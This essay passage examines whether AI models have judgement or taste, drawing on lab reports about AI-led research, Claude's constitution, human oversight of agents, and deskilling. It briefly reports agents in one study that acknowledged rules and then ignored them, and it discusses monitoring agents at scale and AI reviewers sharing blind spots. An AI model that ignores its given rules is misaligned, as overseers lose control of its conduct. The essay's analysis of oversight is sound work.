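Human peer review isn't a very consistent standard to compare models with. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A model that disagreed with a committee on a quarter of papers would therefore agree with it about as often as another committee does.

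Reviews of computer code are easier to check, because bugs tend to show up later. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they take effect. Anthropic also ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of them bugs that skilled engineers had missed.

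That is useful even if Claude has no judgement in any deeper sense, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Anthropic doesn't count those. But Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts, and a reviewer that's good at catching people's mistakes may be worse at catching those of a similar model, since the two may share blind spots.

### What the laboratories say about their own models

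AI companies can observe far more of this work than outside researchers. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because cancelling a project takes one sentence, while carrying one out takes perhaps fifty pages of code.

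Its figures on human help are more informative. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70 out of 100 such tasks and people stepped in on 40 of those, the agents would have completed only 30 without help. A person may step in only to supply a password, or may point out that the agent is solving the wrong problem. The count includes both kinds of help and leaves out bad decisions that nobody noticed.

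Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On this scale, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, so it can lead a task that somebody else decided was worth doing. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured.

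Anthropic derived the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If the models always exaggerated Claude's role to the same degree, that would hardly explain such a large rise. But staff may have changed how they write about their work, now that they expect Claude to do most of it.

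### A test on researchers' mistakes

In its June report, Anthropic tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had started on what turned out to be a detour. It showed models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, won 64%.

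Anthropic warns that this isn't a fair comparison between models and people, because it deliberately chose moments when the person could have done better. Choosing those moments can strongly favour the model. Suppose a researcher chooses well 90% of the time and a model chooses well 64% of the time, whether or not the researcher does. If testers keep only the moments when she chose badly, the model will beat her in 64% of them, even though she is a much better judge overall.

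The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, since both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, the standard error of each figure is about 4 percentage points, so the later model is probably better. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, and a suggestion can look good to another copy of Claude and still fail.

Claude has done much better when people supplied a way to measure success. In another project Anthropic describes, agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents never had to decide what would count as a good answer. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues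 did have to decide that, and they got it wrong.

### How far to trust these reports

AI companies and the study by Kirgis and colleagues describe much the same weakness in models' judgement. Anthropic wrote in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, and OpenAI still leaves that choice to people. This agreement is better evidence than any single percentage, because the companies and the researchers would be tempted to exaggerate in opposite directions. The companies benefit from appearing advanced, while some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people.

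Outsiders could check more of the companies' claims if they saw the underlying evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had seen that evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

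### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

Anthropic also relies on Claude's judgement when deciding how Claude should behave. In January 2026 it published a new constitution describing the conduct and character it wants Claude to have. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise it mostly explains what matters and why, and Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh those considerations.

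Anthropic's main reason for preferring judgement to rules is that rules can't anticipate every situation. A rule that a model must answer every medical question by telling the user to see a doctor would usually be harmless, but it would be useless to a sailor with an infected hand who is four days from the nearest port. Anthropic also worries that a model with a rigid rule to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person it's talking to, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about that person.

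The constitution accepts that rules have advantages. People can predict what a rule-following model will do and see when it has broken a rule, and it's harder to argue such a model into doing something bad. These advantages matter most when a mistake would be catastrophic, which is why the prohibition on biological weapons has no exceptions.

This approach assumes that Claude's good judgement in familiar cases will carry over to new ones. If Claude could only reproduce the verdicts of good judges, it would have no verdict to copy in the sailor's case, and might confidently give him dangerous advice. The useless rule would at least fail predictably. Earlier tests give some reason for concern, since models have changed their moral verdicts when a question's format changed and have missed important facts among irrelevant ones.

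Anthropic doesn't rely completely on this assumption. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even if Claude's own ethical judgement seems to favour doing so. The reason is that training might have given Claude bad values or mistaken beliefs without anyone, including Claude, noticing.

Applying rules also takes some judgement, and models don't always follow them. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent decided that they had explored enough. A rule with an exception like this is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever can grant the exception. The agents also acknowledged the rules about exploration but later ignored them.

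### When matching verdicts is enough

For a lot of work, it doesn't matter whether a model has judgement or only gives the verdicts that a good judge would give. Suppose a magazine uses a model to sort 4,000 submissions by genre, and the model sends 3% of them, or 120 stories, to the wrong desk. If each one takes a minute to forward, correcting the mistakes takes two hours, whereas sorting all the submissions by hand at a minute each would take about 67 hours.

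A good record is also strong evidence when there are many similar cases. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 cases chosen at random from its normal work, its error rate is very likely below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 right answers in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. With a record like that, whether the model understands genre matters only for reasons other than its accuracy on that work.

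Pamuk would assign each kind of decision to people or AI by comparing how often each makes mistakes and how bad those mistakes are. People can be cruel or self-interested, so they may do worse than AI even at decisions that seem to call for judgement.

Taste also matters less when trials are quick and cheap. If testing an idea takes ten minutes and costs almost nothing, a laboratory can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works. Anthropic similarly argues that most progress in AI comes from small improvements, so research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never acquires good taste. But a laboratory can't run a hundred experiments that each occupy its largest computers for a month, so someone has to judge beforehand which ones are worth running.

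### When the source of a verdict matters

The record of 3,000 right answers is very little evidence of how the model will handle a case unlike any of them. The magazine might receive its first story told entirely through a family's grocery lists. The model may file it under cookery if it recognises genre by vocabulary, but is more likely to get it right if it responds to how the text functions. The magazine can't tell from the record which of these the model does, so it needs a test that changes one feature at a time.

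Because a model may make mistakes in new cases, there is reason to find out what it responds to before relying on it there. People make mistakes in new cases too, so a person isn't always the better choice. Whether the model cares about stories doesn't matter much for this purpose, as long as it responds to the right things in them.

Slow feedback causes a similar problem. A foundation that gives research grants may wait ten years to learn which projects were worthwhile. If it chooses projects with a model that has learned to pick fashionable topics, it could repeat the mistake in ten rounds of grants before the first results come in. Until then, the model has no record for the foundation to rely on.

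A model's good record can also stop predicting how well it will judge when people have a reason to mislead it. Suppose half of the papers submitted to a conference are sound, and a model approves only papers that discuss their own limitations. If 80% of the sound papers do this and 20% of the unsound ones do, the model will be right 80% of the time. If all the authors then learn what the model favours and add a paragraph on limitations, it will approve every paper and be right only 50% of the time. A reviewer who checked whether the stated limitations were the real ones would be much harder to fool.

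Repeated errors are another danger, and they're easy to miss. Suppose five magazines each reject 30% of the good stories they receive. If their editors make mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same good story is

0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

or about 1 in 400. If all five use the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance is 30%. Each magazine still rejects 30% of good stories, so none of them would notice anything wrong from its own record. But a writer whose work the model dislikes would have nowhere else to send it.

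Human editors aren't fully independent either, since many went to the same universities and read the same magazines. Using five different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Models from different companies may make the same ones, judging by how often they agreed on the economists' questions.

### Responsibility for decisions

Some people think a person should make certain decisions even if a model would decide just as well. Yang argues for this in *Against Moral Deference* (2026), using Aristotle's view that an agent is responsible for an act only if it controls what it does and is aware of the morally important details of the situation. Yang thinks advanced AI could meet the first condition but not the second. He concludes that people can't really hand moral authority over to AI, and so have a decisive reason to keep the final say.

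The second part of this argument is too optimistic. An official who has to answer for a decision has a reason to make it carefully, but she also has a reason to excuse herself by saying that the system recommended it. That excuse may be more tempting because a model can't be responsible for the decision.

Human supervision also doesn't guarantee that a person has judged each decision. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Each week an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one flagged record in 2,000, reached a person. People therefore didn't judge most of the agents' individual decisions. This arrangement may be a sensible use of people's time, and Anthropic is still responsible for its agents, much as a newspaper's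 editor is responsible for pages she hasn't read.

How a model reaches a verdict matters here even if the verdict is right. A scientist whose grant application has failed can reasonably ask why, and ask someone to reconsider if the reason is bad. As earlier experiments showed, a model's explanation may leave out what decided the verdict. If the foundation gives the scientist that explanation, they may spend a year fixing a fault that did not affect the verdict.

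Pamuk suggests that the political theorist Mark Coeckelbergh's account of judgement could help identify which decisions people should keep. On this account, political decisions require judgement, which people develop by dealing with other citizens and their points of view, while calculation may be enough for technical decisions. For example, a computer can find the fastest bus route through six villages, but whether to drop the smallest village to save ten minutes is a political question.

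Political decisions often look technical. If a council asks a model for the most efficient route, the model may drop a village to save ten minutes, without anyone having decided that the time saved mattered more than the people there. To decide that political question herself, a person would first have to notice it, which takes judgement.

### Procedures that replaced judgement before AI

Critics often compare AI with a wise person who considers each case carefully, but Pamuk points out that calculation was replacing judgement long before current AI existed. She compares Smith's fear that people will come to value calculation over judgement with older fears about technocracy, in which technical methods take over decisions that should involve judgement. She also suggests that AI may be partly a product of this trend, since a society that already values calculation is likely to build machines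 that calculate.

Her point changes what we should compare a model with. Many banks already decide on loans with a credit score, so a model that handles loan applications may be replacing a formula rather than a bank manager who knows the town. A formula can't take account of a letter explaining that the applicant missed two payments while she was in hospital. A language model might, which would bring back some attention to particular circumstances.

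But a simple formula has some advantages. The bank can publish it, an applicant can check the arithmetic, and two people with the same figures get the same answer. A model that reads letters may favour good writing, and therefore educated applicants, and that bias would be harder to prove than a fault in a formula.

### Losing the skill

People who rely on a model may also get worse at judging for themselves. When announcing a study, Sapienza University warned that people, especially younger ones, increasingly delegate judgement itself to AI. The study compared how models and people rated news sites, but didn't follow anyone over time to see whether their judgement declined.

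In its June report, Anthropic quotes one employee who uses the models heavily and hadn't written any code for about five months. Another heavy user described days when everything broke and they realised they had "no idea" what they had been doing. OpenAI reports that fewer of its researchers now come to office hours for help with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it may be one. But new researchers may also have learned some of their judgement at those sessions, by watching an experienced colleague work out what had gone wrong.

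Yang thinks AI could improve people's practical wisdom if they use it well. It could take over tiring routine work, and people could learn from the cases where they and the model disagree. Learning from disagreement seems most likely to work if people commit to a view before they see the model's. A trainee editor who reads the model's verdict first may never find out that she would have disagreed.

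A magazine could test this with three groups of trainees. The first would judge stories with a model's verdict in front of them, the second would write down their own verdict before seeing the model's, and the third would work without the model. After six months, all three groups would judge new stories without the model. If the second group did best, Yang would be right about how to use the model, and if the third did best, the model would have hindered the other groups' learning.

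Losing human editors' skill would be more serious if models can only reproduce other people's judgement, because they would have nobody left to learn from and their taste would slowly go out of date. A model that judges well for itself could still assess new kinds of stories.

### Relying on a model's taste

*But where does taste come from?*, by the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), questions the hope that taste will be left to humans, as Celine Nguyen does. Lemmer-Webber thinks people with this hope compare themselves to figures like Steve Jobs and the record producer Rick Rubin, who are famous for their taste rather than for making things themselves. But Jobs and Rubin chose among work by people who had exceptional taste themselves, whereas she thinks a language model produces averages.

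She argues that people develop taste by making things. They try something and find they don't like it, or have an accident that turns out well. Using a model removes these experiences and may also dull the taste a person already has. She gives the example of a blogger whose post about taste sounded to many readers like a language model. The blogger agreed, and partly blamed a year of reading model-written text every day.

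This is one person's account, and part of her argument goes too far. People can judge fiction well without writing any, and a model trained on one author's complete works needn't produce averages. But her point about daily exposure is plausible, because whatever people practise on shapes their taste, including model-written prose if that is most of what they read.

Whether relying on a model's taste defeats the point of having one's own depends on what the taste is for. An editor chooses stories for her readers, who lose nothing if a model helps her find a good one. They might even gain if the model picks out a strong story near the bottom of the pile that she would have been too tired to notice.

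It's different when she chooses a novel to read on holiday. She could ask a model for a recommendation, as she might ask a friend, and then find out for herself whether she likes the book. She would still be using her own taste, and using it on something new. If she also adopts the model's opinion of the book, C. Thi Nguyen's comparison with taking a taxi to the finish line applies, however good a judge the model is.
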